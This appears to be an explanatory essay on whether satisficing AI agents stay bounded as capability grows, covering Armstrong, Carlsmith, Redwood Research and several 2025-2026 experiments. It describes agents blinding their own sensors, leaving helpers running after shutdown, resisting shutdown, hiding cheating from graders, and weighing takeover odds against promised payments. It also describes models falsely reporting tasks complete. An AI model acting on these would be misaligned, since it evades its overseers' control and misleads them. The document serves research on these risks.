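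A less drastic solution is for Sally to raise her threshold to 10 before the toss. She would then refuse the 9, just as a maximiser would. So an agent can have a good reason to raise its sufficiency standard without changing its final goal. But Sally, who is no more capable than before, raises hers because a good result after a win has to make up for a poor one after a loss.

If staying a satisficer already meets the target, the agent has no reason to change. Several commenters made this objection to Armstrong's argument. Such an agent can still get things done, contrary to one reply, because it may be above its threshold only if it expects to do the work. If the waterworks system expects to buy the cheap filter next week, its expected utility is already 0.90. It will still have to buy the filter next week, or its expected utility will fall.

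But the system also has no reason to resist changing. If bad news lowers its expected utility to 0.80, it has to look for another plan, which could be to become a maximiser. Designers might try to prevent this by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the threshold. According to a reply in the same discussion, that would backfire because the agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it passed the threshold, since its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information. For example, a waterworks system with this rule might disconnect its own sensors.

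### Where the limit goes

Much of the dispute about Armstrong's argument comes from two definitions of a satisficer. His definition caps expected utility, which one critic wrote as min(E[U], 9). The critic thought it more natural to cap the utility of each outcome and then take the average, which gives E[min(U, 9)]. The two differ most for a gamble with a tiny chance of a huge payoff.

| Option | E[U] | min(E[U], 9) | E[min(U, 9)] |
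|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A 90% chance of 10 paperclips, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An agent that caps its expected utility rates all three options equally, even though the gamble will almost certainly produce nothing. It has no objection to becoming a maximiser of U, which would take the gamble. An agent that caps the utility of each outcome would object strongly, because it considers the gamble practically worthless. But that agent already maximises min(U, 9), so it has the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip counter to keep checking its work.

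Another critic objected that Armstrong had built his conclusion into his definition of a satisficer. If the limit is outside the utility function, the critic argued, the agent will see it as an obstacle and remove it. The critic compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. Armstrong replied that they disagreed only about the word "satisficer", since the agents he called satisficers tend to become maximisers and the ones the critic called satisficers are maximisers already. The critic accepted this.

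The choice of definition still matters to anyone building an AI. An agent that fits Armstrong's definition can stop, but it has no reason to keep its limit. Under the critic's definition, the agent has a reason to keep the limit because it is part of what the agent wants, but the agent may never stop working. Penalising it for making more than 9 paperclips wouldn't solve this, because it could keep checking forever that there were exactly 9. Another commenter suggests subtracting a penalty for effort from the agent's utility. This can end the work, and the limit can survive self-modification because the penalty is part of the agent's own utility. But as in the earlier waterworks calculation, it protects other people only if the penalty takes into account what matters to them.

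### An agent with an upper limit

Armstrong later described an agent that would not, in general, turn itself into a maximiser of its utility function. His "doubly bounded satisficer" aims to keep its expected utility within a range:

q ≤ E[U] ≤ r

This agent has a reason not to become a maximiser, because doing so could take it above r. *Agents that don't become maximisers*, another of Armstrong's posts from 2017, places this agent in a wider class of agents that maximise f(E[U]), where f rises in some places and falls in others. For an ordinary satisficer, f jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and never falls, so anything a maximiser would choose is acceptable to it.

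In Armstrong's example, an agent has three actions, which give it a utility of 0, 5 or 10, and its expected utility must be between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one action, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it fixes its choices in advance, it has eight possible plans, including these four:

| Plan | Choice between 0 and 5 | Choice between 5 and 10 | Choice between 10 and 0 | Expected utility |
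|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the higher | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Take the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Go round in a circle | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Go round the other way | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Only the two circular plans are acceptable. They have the same pattern as the preferences of Omohundro's traveller, who pays for one trip after another. No maximiser would have such preferences, but this agent loses nothing from its circular plan because it makes only one choice.

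An agent that waits to see which action is unavailable doesn't need the circular plan. It can take the action worth 5 if that is available, and otherwise choose randomly between 0 and 10. But if the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, an agent left with 0 and 4 could not get above 4. It would then want to rewrite itself in advance to follow a circular plan, which would not make it a maximiser.

An upper limit matters only if it is below what a maximiser could achieve, so an AI that becomes more capable has to hold back more. Suppose the waterworks system had to keep the chance of safe water between 0.85 and 0.95. Once it had the better filter, it would have to make the water less safe on purpose. It could also use an extreme plan that made safe water certain, such as taking over the town, with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the water unsafe. Armstrong recognises that allowing this mixture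 of an extreme plan and a deliberately bad one is a weakness of the design.

The agent may also have a reason to avoid learning things. Armstrong compares it to someone who wants to stay roughly 50% sure of a claim and so should not watch a video that would settle it. In the comments, he calls the design highly unstable and expects it to usually turn into something else very quickly. The agent is a counterexample to the idea that every agent able to modify itself becomes a maximiser, but Armstrong says it isn't directly useful for anything.

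### Helpers that outlast the task

An agent could also keep its threshold and have other agents do the work. Tim Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009), imagines people telling a machine to switch itself off, then finding that the machines it built and the contractors it hired are still working on its task. *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), by Armstrong, extends the problem to other limits. An AI allowed only a certain amount of computing could use it to build a helper with no such limit. The AI would have no motive to shut the helper down, even if it wanted to shut itself down.

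Suppose the waterworks AI needs a 99.9% chance of safe water. It could write a program that checks the pumps until December, or one that makes the water as safe as possible. Both would meet its threshold, and the second might be simpler to write because it needs no target or end date. If it chose the second, the AI would stop while the program kept running. The townspeople would see what looked like a rise in the AI's standard, although the AI would still count 99.9% as enough.

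Tyler proposes making the AI treat the machines it builds as parts of its own body, so that switching itself off includes switching them off. It should also keep track of its contractors and tell them to stop. Before shutting down, it would enter a quiet state in which its utility depended on no longer doing its earlier work. Tyler thinks this would be pretty effective, though not free of risk.

Armstrong is less hopeful, because he doubts that anyone can define a helper. A helper might be a company, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. The best definition he has found is an intelligence that plans and reacts to events, but an AI could design helpers that didn't "react" in whatever sense the definition used. Limiting the AI's total influence on the world avoids some of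 this problem, because the limit would also cover what it does through helpers. But if the definition of influence had gaps, helpers could still exploit them.

Tyler also finds a problem with giving an AI an end date. If it cares about what happens after that date, it has a reason to leave helpers behind. If it doesn't, it may leave problems for after the date. For example, a machine that cares about nothing after 2100 might put off dealing with its waste until then. A waterworks system that only had to keep the water safe until 31 December could run the pumps so hard that they failed in January.

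The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI will prefer not to improve itself if it can see that an improved AI could harm it, but doesn't yet know how to give that AI the right goals. In Salib's example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the hardware that its maker runs on. Copying the maker's goal might not prevent this. If the goal counts only the paperclips that an AI makes itself, the copy becomes a rival for resources.

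This danger would deter a satisficer less than a maximiser. Suppose a successor is worth 0.99 if it has the right goal and 0 if it doesn't. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.85 would accept a 14% chance of the wrong goal, because 0.86 × 0.99 is just above 0.85. A maximiser that could get 0.95 without a successor would accept at most a 4% chance.

Salib's argument also applies mainly to gains in capability, but a satisficer can drop its threshold without becoming more capable. If its program stores the threshold as a number, it can do this with a single edit. A neural network may have no such number, so the agent might have to retrain itself and risk damaging its goals. However, an agent built on a language model can change some of its behaviour just by editing its prompt.

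### The case against lazy AI

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to proposals for a lazy AI. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a person who hates work and sees a reasonable chance of creating a hard-working servant who would do all of it for ever. Even someone who would otherwise do the job and then stop might find it about as easy to build the servant. Another page of the supplement, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI would not mind removing its own laziness if that took little effort.

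The reasoning is stronger for an AI that dislikes effort than for one that just stops when it has done enough. Suppose running the waterworks takes 10 units of effort a year, and building a helper to run it takes 50. An AI that wants to minimise effort should build the helper if the job will last more than five years. If the AI becomes more capable and can build the helper with 5 units of effort, while running the waterworks still takes 10 a year, it should build the helper even for a one-year job. An AI that just stops at its threshold has no such incentive and, like Armstrong's satisficer, could either build the helper or do the job itself.

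Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a huge international project that trains an AI on practice problems and penalises it for doing too much, trying harder than a problem requires, or persisting when a problem would take too much effort. They expect the AI to talk and act as if it were easily satisfied, and to turn down some invitations to build a harder-working AI. But they predict that this would not last in an AI capable enough to cure cancer, especially once it began to reflect on and modify itself. This prediction rests on their untested view that limited effort is an unstable basis for planning. They also doubt that companies would try such training, because lazy AIs would be less profitable.

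They also describe asking people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would let a reliable genie wipe out malaria. The question is a good way to find out whether someone acts modestly because they want little or because getting more would take effort. But it can't show which of these would explain an AI's modest behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce AIs that stop. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), Jemal Young asks how a model could acquire a goal that it never finishes. Someone replied that a model trained to be helpful has no natural stopping point. Young answered that developers already train models to be helpful and the models "stop just fine", and that the idea of an AI becoming a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty has no empirical support so far. Young agrees that a goal of maximising user engagement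 would have no stopping point. Current models' behaviour is good evidence that training for helpfulness doesn't have to produce endless work, but it is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also expect training to produce lazy behaviour at first.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. Like Thorstad, he argues that an AI's other motives, including an aversion to risking failure, could outweigh an open-ended wish. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that taking over the world would have practically no downside for the AI.

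Carlsmith would rely on motives that work as filters. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. An AI could similarly reject any plan that involved creating successors that would not follow its instructions. Such a filter would address the weakness Armstrong found in thresholds, because it would exclude the maximising helper that they let through.

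He also doubts that the benefits of consistency will turn agents into maximisers. Inconsistency may do them little harm, and someone who wants to succeed may gain more from a course in public speaking than from making their preferences fit a utility function. He does not think that training has to produce exactly the right motives, either. Image classifiers make mistakes that people would not, yet they are reliable enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike those they learned from. Similarly, an AI's filter would have to work only in the situations the AI met.

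One of those situations might be a chance to get around the filter. Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may find a harmful plan that its filters don't cover. If a filter excluded building another AI, for example, the AI might hire a company to build one. He also thinks a filter should have limited weight, since an absolute ban could make the AI too cautious to be useful. If the weight were too small, though, the AI would override the filter when the stakes were high.

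Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate capability, which he wants to use to help make later ones safe. He thinks relying on an AI to turn down power would be extremely dangerous if it had strange motives and was smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about superintelligence, so much of the disagreement is about whether restraints that work at intermediate capability would last long enough for people to find better ones.

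## Satiable and open-ended rewards as capability grows

Filters like Carlsmith's forbid certain ways of getting more. A designer could also try to remove the AI's reason for wanting more by giving it a reward that stops rising once it has done enough. Whether this works depends on the exact shape of the reward and on whether the trained AI behaves as the reward implies.

### Four reward shapes

Suppose the town needs 10 million litres of clean water a day, and the waterworks system delivers x million. Its designers could choose any of these rewards:

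- linear: x
- capped: min(x, 10)
- saturating: x/(1 + x)
- homeostatic: −(x − 10)²

A homeostatic reward is highest at a set point and falls equally on both sides of it, so 2 million litres too many is as bad as 2 million too few. The system can deliver at most 10 million litres at first, and later 100 million.

| Reward | Best reward with a limit of 10 | Best reward with a limit of 100 | Gain | Reason to go beyond 10? |
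|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 | 90 | Yes, and it never weakens |
| Capped | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| Saturating | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.081 | Yes, but it keeps getting weaker |
| Homeostatic | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, and it has a reason not to |

The homeostatic system gains nothing because it still delivers 10. If it delivered 100, its reward would be −8,100. But greater capability helps a system that is still short of its target. If the limit rose from 2 to 20, the capped system would gain 8 and the homeostatic one 64, and both would then stop at 10.

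The saturating reward is bounded but not satiable, because more water always increases it but never brings it to 1. Its gain of 0.081 can't be compared directly with the gain of 90, since the two rewards use different scales. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 doesn't change which action gives the most reward, so a system with no other goal will pursue a gain of 0.081 as readily as it would pursue a gain of 81.

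As with the waterworks' safety checks, a cost can stop it. If each million litres costs k on the same scale as the reward, the system stops when

1/(1 + x)² = k, so x = 1/√k − 1

With k at 0.0001, it stops at 99. If greater capability cuts k to a hundredth of that, it stops at 999, even though its total cost falls from about 0.01 to 0.001. In both cases, the capped system stops at 10, the homeostatic one stops just short of 10, and the linear one never stops.

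A bounded reward limits the risks a system will take. Suppose a system can deliver 10 for certain, or try a plan that would let it deliver up to 100 if it worked and nothing if it failed. The linear system will try the plan if the chance of success is above 10%. The saturating system needs a chance of about 92%, because delivering 10 already earns it most of the reward it could ever get. The capped and homeostatic systems would refuse the plan if it had any chance of failing. A bounded reward is therefore enough to make a system cautious, but the system still has a reason to continue unless the reward is also satiable.

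Diminishing returns do not guarantee a bound either. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the number of litres, each litre is worth less than the one before, but every tenfold increase still adds about 2.3. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) suggests that homeostatic rewards suit end goals that have a healthy range, while diminishing returns suit open-ended instrumental goals. At the waterworks, chlorine has a healthy range, and the repair fund is an open-ended instrumental goal. Diminishing returns would stop the system from neglecting everything else for the fund, but would never give it a reason to stop saving.

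Even a homeostatic reward leaves something to improve when the system can't control the level perfectly. If the level varies around an average of m with a variance of v, the expected reward is

−(m − 10)² − v

A system that hits 10 on average can still gain by reducing the variance, v. Cutting v from 4 to 0.04 raises the expected reward by 3.96, which might justify better valves and more sensors. The reward limits how much water the system delivers, but not how much effort it puts into delivering exactly that amount. Designers could reduce this incentive by rewarding every level between 9 and 11 equally.

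### How training might produce an open-ended goal

Developers choose the reward, but the AI may learn goals that differ from it, including in whether they can ever be fully satisfied. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Young suggests that developers might train an AI on tasks that have no end, or use a reward that keeps accumulating for as long as the AI continues. Young's example of the second is *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race.

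Suppose an agent earns 1 point a step by circling, and each step of delay makes a point count for 1% less. Circling for ever is worth

1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

so the agent should finish the race only if finishing is worth more than 100. A penalty of 1 point a step would make circling worthless. An agent can therefore learn endless behaviour from a reward that its designers meant to end.

Training might also produce an AI with an open-ended goal of its own that happened to score well on limited tasks. Researchers call this mesa-optimisation. Young considers it possible but very unlikely, because the goal would have to last beyond the training task, work better than simpler habits, and survive any penalty for wasted computation. The first condition may be less of an obstacle, because a goal like "Keep the water safe" has no time limit. An AI could learn it from one-day exercises and still be pursuing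 it a year later.

Much of what an AI learns may be too small to count as a goal of this kind. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes a motivation as a pattern in the AI that favours actions expected to lead to some result, which can be as minor as closing an open bracket. An AI could have many such motivations without any coherent long-term goal.

Young does not expect instrumental goals to become open-ended, because they lose their purpose once the main goal is complete. This assumes that the main goal can be completed. A reply suggests that AIs that can model their own training might develop preferences about their future, such as not being modified. Young finds this plausible but vague, and recalls a Palisade Research study in which models that resisted shutdown said they wanted to complete their task. If that was their real reason, their wish to keep running should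 have ended when the task did.

An AI could also pick up open-ended human goals, such as acquiring resources, from its training text, or act them out while playing a character. And some developers may want an open-ended AI. Another commenter expects people to build AIs that they can tell to make things really great for humanity. Even an AI that did this well would have an open-ended goal. The same commenter makes a similar point about asking AIs to work out how to align a superintelligence, because an AI writing the specification for one would have to answer many questions about what the future should be like.

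This commenter also holds the more ambitious view that a capable mind would almost inevitably care about the world broadly. The commenter argues that people who discovered they lived in a simulation would want to stop anyone from switching off the computer, although nothing in their evolution or experience had trained them for that. The commenter adds that exact indifference between two options is unusual, since there is normally some reason to prefer one.

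The capped reward is perfectly flat above 10, but training is unlikely to produce preferences that are perfectly flat anywhere. If the AI's learned preference sloped even slightly upward above 10, its goal would be open-ended, and the sum-of-preferences argument would apply. If it sloped slightly downward, the goal would be homeostatic. The argument gives no reason to expect an upward slope rather than a downward one, and neither does the simulation example, because it relies on what people already care about. The commenter admits that there is no good written defence of the view.

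One objection to Young's inference from current models' behaviour is that they stop because they perform worse as a conversation gets longer and can learn little within it. On this view, a model with the same values and better abilities would start to maximise. This might explain why a model gives up on a month-long project, but it explains poorly why a model stops after answering a short question, when it still has plenty of capacity to check its answer again.

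### An agent that could reset its own needs

An AI can also fail to behave as its reward implies, even when that reward is strictly limited. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a simple learning agent in a small grid world. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It had three needs, which were to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount every step, up to a maximum of 1, and the matching action reduced it. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the levels of the needs, the agent's overall drive was

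D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At each step, the agent received a reward equal to the fall in D, or a penalty if D rose. Reaching the goal earned a separate reward, which was almost 1 if the agent was quick.

The rewards from needs can't accumulate without limit. Over a whole episode they add up to

D(start) − D(end)

because all the values in between cancel out. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, so the total is at most 0.75. When a need grows and the agent relieves it, the reward for relief only makes up for the earlier penalty. Metoyer proves that this ceiling applies to every possible strategy, including when later rewards count for less.

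In some runs, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a reset that brought all three needs to zero. An agent could use it at the start, collect the full 0.75 at once and then go to the goal. In all 200 grid layouts Metoyer checked, resetting once or twice on the way to the goal would earn at least 1.46. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, so abandoning the task was never the best strategy.

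The agents still abandoned the task when the reset was available, learning to solve it in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. They solved another puzzle, with a key, a locked door and a ball, in none of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it. In the first puzzle, agents with the reset usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of episodes. They earned 93–96% of the maximum reward available from their needs, but less than half of the total reward they could have earned.

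These agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, rather than pressing the reset obsessively. The reset took up between 6% and 27% of their steps, where purely random choice would give 14%. Metoyer says they failed to learn the task. This is probably partly because, once an agent has reset its needs, it earns almost nothing for picking up the key or opening the door, and those rewards would otherwise guide it towards the goal. But this can't be the full explanation, because agents trained with no needs at all solved the first puzzle in 11 of 20 runs, while comparable agents with needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20.

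Charging for each reset brought the task back.

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the puzzle, the best strategy includes a reset only if the penalty for resetting is less than about 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that at a penalty of 0.1 the agents would keep resetting and still fail, but they recovered. They learned more slowly than at a penalty of 1, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still reset at least once an episode. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty at which they start to recover is uncertain.

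When there was no reset, growing needs could also lead to pointless work, with some agents repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. In one version of the training, no agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Doing this kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, so these agents lost more than they gained. The habit never appeared under a different training setting and did not last in the puzzle with the ball.

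The needs grew with time, at a rate that Metoyer fixed in advance, and not with the agent's capability, so this isn't good evidence for an AI whose needs grow with its capability until it can't satisfy them. A more capable agent would have had less trouble with them. The shortest solution typically took 17 steps, during which a need growing by 1/160 a step rises by only about 0.11. If the agent took 170 steps, the same need would reach its maximum. For needs to grow with capability, a designer would have to make the growth rate depend on how well the agent was doing. Even then the ceiling of 0.75 would remain, because it doesn't depend on the growth rate.

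### Language models that drift past a set point

Language models have had trouble with similar tasks. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in text simulations with 100 steps per run. In the simplest homeostatic task, a model chose how many potatoes to eat to keep one internal level near a target. Random changes also pushed the level up or down, so the right response to a high level was to eat nothing and wait. A harder version had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. The models received a reward at every step, which fell if a level was too far from its target in either direction.

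Both models mostly succeeded with one level. With two, they often did well at first and then let one level rise far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to 100 for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more for the second level and finished 227 above the target. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 at almost every step, was consuming 320 units at a time near the end, and finished 10,978 above the target.

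In another task, which had no targets, a model could collect up to 10 units a step, divided between two resources. Each extra unit of a resource was worth less than the one before, so the best approach was to keep the two totals about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, then put all 10 into the first resource at every step, and ended with 1,076 of it and 154 of the other. With a logarithmic reward for each total, a unit of the neglected resource would by then have been worth about seven times as much as a unit of the first. Adding a sentence to the instructions about the benefit of balance improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

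It is unclear how often the models failed, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates and their tables show selected runs. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averaging would hide when each run went wrong and which objective the model had favoured. Some runs succeeded to the end, but models that went wrong usually did not recover. *BioBlue* says the failures emerge "reliably", but *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) says models "occasionally flip" and proposes a "Runaway Index" to measure how often and how soon they do.

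Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. A model might copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. It might fall back on a maximising habit it learned in training. Its training might have added rewards together in a way that let it neglect one of them. Or a long, repetitive task might disturb its internal state, much as boredom or stress affects people.

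Copying explains the details of several runs well. A model that continues the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 will write 35, whether or not it has a drive to get more food. In a task about harvesting a crop that regrows, GPT-4o mini repeated a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units even after the crop had reached its maximum and the model could have harvested more. A general tendency to maximise would not produce that cycle. Adding rewards together could explain why a model neglected one resource in the balancing task, but it explains overshooting a target less well, because consuming too much of one resource lowered the reward for that resource without raising the reward for the other. Pihlakas notes that the models continued even when their rewards became negative.

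Research on other long tasks also supports copying as the explanation. *UltraHorizon* (2025) describes agents that become locked into their early assumptions and habits, and reports that their output generally became less varied as a task went on. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents over weeks of replayed events. In one run, a Claude Haiku agent produced a daily digest normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. A Qwen agent did nothing every time the system woke it. If agents can drift into doing nothing as well as into doing too much, the common cause is more likely to be repetition than a tendency to maximise.

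The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also gives copying as the likelier explanation, but does not explain why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one objective. Boredom or stress does not easily explain this either, because the task with one level was just as long and repetitive. Pihlakas suggests a useful test: hide the model's earlier actions and show it only the current levels, which are all it needs to choose well. Copying would be the likely cause if the model then stayed near the targets, but something else would have to explain the behaviour if it kept pushing a high level higher.

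Like Metoyer's agents, these models behaved badly even though their reward gave them no incentive to. This is a reason not to rely on the shape of a reward alone, but it isn't evidence that a sufficiency standard rises with capability. Each model's capability stayed the same during a run, and the study did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model. If copying is the cause, a more capable model might be better at noticing that the pattern had stopped making sense.

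### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

Developers may accidentally give an AI some satiable preferences, such as a wish for high scores from whatever grades its work. Redwood Research argued in 2026 for satisfying such preferences when this takes few resources, partly because refusing has risks. If developers punish an AI whenever they catch it cheating for a better score, it may learn to cheat only where they can't see. It would have less reason to cheat if they gave it the score anyway, as long as they did not catch it undermining their control.

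To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice on a real task between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, with some neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two options. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and its favourite cheap thing is worth 1, the payment is worth about 0.99.

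Suppose the AI could get that favourite thing by overpowering its developers, with a chance of success p, and would get the neutral outcome if it failed. If it believes with probability q that the developers will keep their promise, it gains by trying only if

p > 0.99q

If the AI fully trusted developers to pay, it would need a chance of success above 99%. If it were only 70% confident of being paid, a chance of about 69% would be enough. The payments therefore work only if the AI expects to receive them, and Redwood Research wants developers to honour their offers even during experiments. An AI may still doubt the offers, since developers have so much control over what it believes.

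The test gives no information about rewards too large for the developers to offer. Suppose they can easily grant up to 100 units of something, and a takeover would bring the AI 10,000.

| Shape of the AI's preference | Payment that passes the 99% test | Chance of success that would make a takeover worthwhile, with complete trust |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at 100 | 99 units | Above 99% |
| Saturating, x/(1 + x) | 49.5 units | Above about 98% |
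| Linear | 99 units | Above about 1% |

The capped and linear AIs would give identical answers in the test, but the linear AI would be far more dangerous. The saturating AI would be almost as cautious as the capped one, even though it could never have enough. So the method can work on a preference that is bounded but not satiable, if a takeover is risky. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method doesn't protect against ambitious preferences that the AI doesn't reveal.

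Satisfying an AI's modest preferences, those that need few resources, could make its ambitious ones more important. If 90% of its motivation comes from modest preferences and the other 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the modest ones leaves the wish for power to guide most of what it does. The AI could still lose its rewards if the developers caught it, so it would be more careful than an AI that wanted only power. Developers would have to be fairly confident that nearly all its unwanted preferences were modest, which is harder to establish than finding a few that are.

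A satisfied AI might also put in less effort. If wanting reward keeps a programming model going after its code has failed for the tenth time, a guaranteed reward could lead it to give up. But its work might improve where developers can't easily check it. Redwood Research compares a reward-seeking AI to a dog trained with food. A hungry dog obeys if obedience is the best way to get fed, but is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when food is lying around. An AI with a guaranteed score could concentrate on doing research well instead of making it look good to a grader.

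Developers could try to restore the extra effort through training. According to the proposal, this might cause "hedonic adaptation", after which cheap payments would no longer satisfy the AI, or it would care much less about losing them. This would be a real rise in what the AI counts as enough, but it would come from training that rewarded the AI for trying harder, not from greater capability itself. Developers could repeat the test after training and adjust the payment, unless no cheap payment was enough any more.

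Finding out what an AI wants may be the biggest practical difficulty. Redwood Research tried a version of the offer on Claude Opus 4.6, where the guaranteed payment was $50 to a charity of its choice. The model reluctantly chose the donation in one attempt and refused both options in the other. It generally denied having preferences. That could be true, or it could have learned that admitting to them is unwelcome. The test also requires preferences that developers can satisfy separately for each task. If an AI wants them to store a permanent copy of it, they can't honestly offer this in one experiment and withhold it in the next, because they will either store the copy or not.

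Redwood Research intends the method for an AI that mostly wants to help, can't yet overpower its developers, and does careless safety research because it is trying to score well. Redwood doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely, and thinks AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control, even if their unwanted preferences took few resources to satisfy. Under the inequality, if an AI's chance of success rises from 50% to 99.9%, a payment worth 0.99 no longer makes cooperation the better choice, even if the AI completely trusts its developers to pay. Its preferences haven't changed and it values the payment just as much, but it can now get the remaining 0.01 at almost no risk.

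## Stopping rules and how they hold up as capability grows

Developers who can't satisfy an AI with a reward or a payment can still give it a rule for when to stop. Every stopping rule needs a threshold and someone or something to judge when it has been met. At the waterworks, the operators chose the threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the system estimates the risk and so judges when the plant has met it. The effect of greater capability depends on who sets the threshold and who does the judging.

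| What ends the work | Who sets the threshold | Who judges | Effect of greater capability | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own judgement | A person or the agent | The agent | Can make the agent stop sooner or later | The system estimates that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 |
| A fixed outside test | A person | A separate checker | Leaves the threshold alone, but makes it easier to pass, honestly or not | A laboratory finds all 90 listed substances below their limits |
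| A budget | A person | A clock or counter | Leaves the limit alone, but lets the agent do more before reaching it | The system has used 1,000 hours of computing |
| An order to halt | A person, at the time | The same person | Makes the order more urgent and harder to enforce | The operators tell the system to stop |

The operators also have to decide what should stop. The town still needs water once the plant is safe enough, so the system should stop improving the plant but keep the pumps running. The system may also have hired builders, scheduled jobs or started programs on other computers, and these will continue after any of the four kinds of stop unless the rule covers them.

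### Agents that judge their own work

Most of the popular software for running AI agents lets the model decide when it has finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 frameworks that run a language model in a loop with tools. In 13 of them, the loop normally ends on a signal from the model, such as a reply that doesn't ask to use a tool, so it can end before the task is done. OpenHands, a coding agent that they examined separately, records a task as finished when the model replies with text alone, even if the model has stopped working halfway through.

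A model can also declare success too early. In one test, an agent had to repair an internet connection until its speed reached 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and signalled that it was done, and the software ended the run.

Wang and colleagues also asked models to end each message to a simulated phone customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached, and compared the tags with the true state of the system. These are the results for four generations of OpenAI models, oldest first:

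| Model | Correct tags while work was under way | Correct tags once the task was done |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

The last column seems at first to show a standard for "enough" that rises with capability. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion after handing a customer over to a human, or before the customer had said anything to suggest the problem was solved. In the other 75 cases it was right 65 times. It may have been waiting for customers to confirm the repair, which is a stricter test than the benchmark's.

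But the models ran with different settings, and this caution depends on the task. Claude Opus 5 was similarly cautious in the phone test, where it gave the right tag 63.6% of the time once a task was done, but it scored 98.8% in a second test with scripted conversations. A cautious tag is also only a report, so it doesn't show that the model did any extra work.

Models' reports about a task can change even when the task itself hasn't. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers withdrew a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The models may have treated the end of their own part as the end of the task. If the waterworks system handed the repair of a leaking pipe to a contractor, it might report the leak as fixed before the contractor had repaired it.

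Agents can also finish a task without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes. The models saw only camera images and got no feedback on whether an action had worked, so a model might turn on a lamp and then keep moving round the room. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9% of tasks but reached it and correctly reported success in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps without reporting anything. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of tasks and correctly reported success in 37.1%.

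Of the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal most often and had the smallest gap between the two scores, at 1.3 points. But the gap did not shrink steadily with ability. Qwen3.6-27B came second and had a gap of 8.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 came last and had a gap of 4.1. An agent that doesn't notice it has succeeded will keep working even if its standard is modest and fixed.

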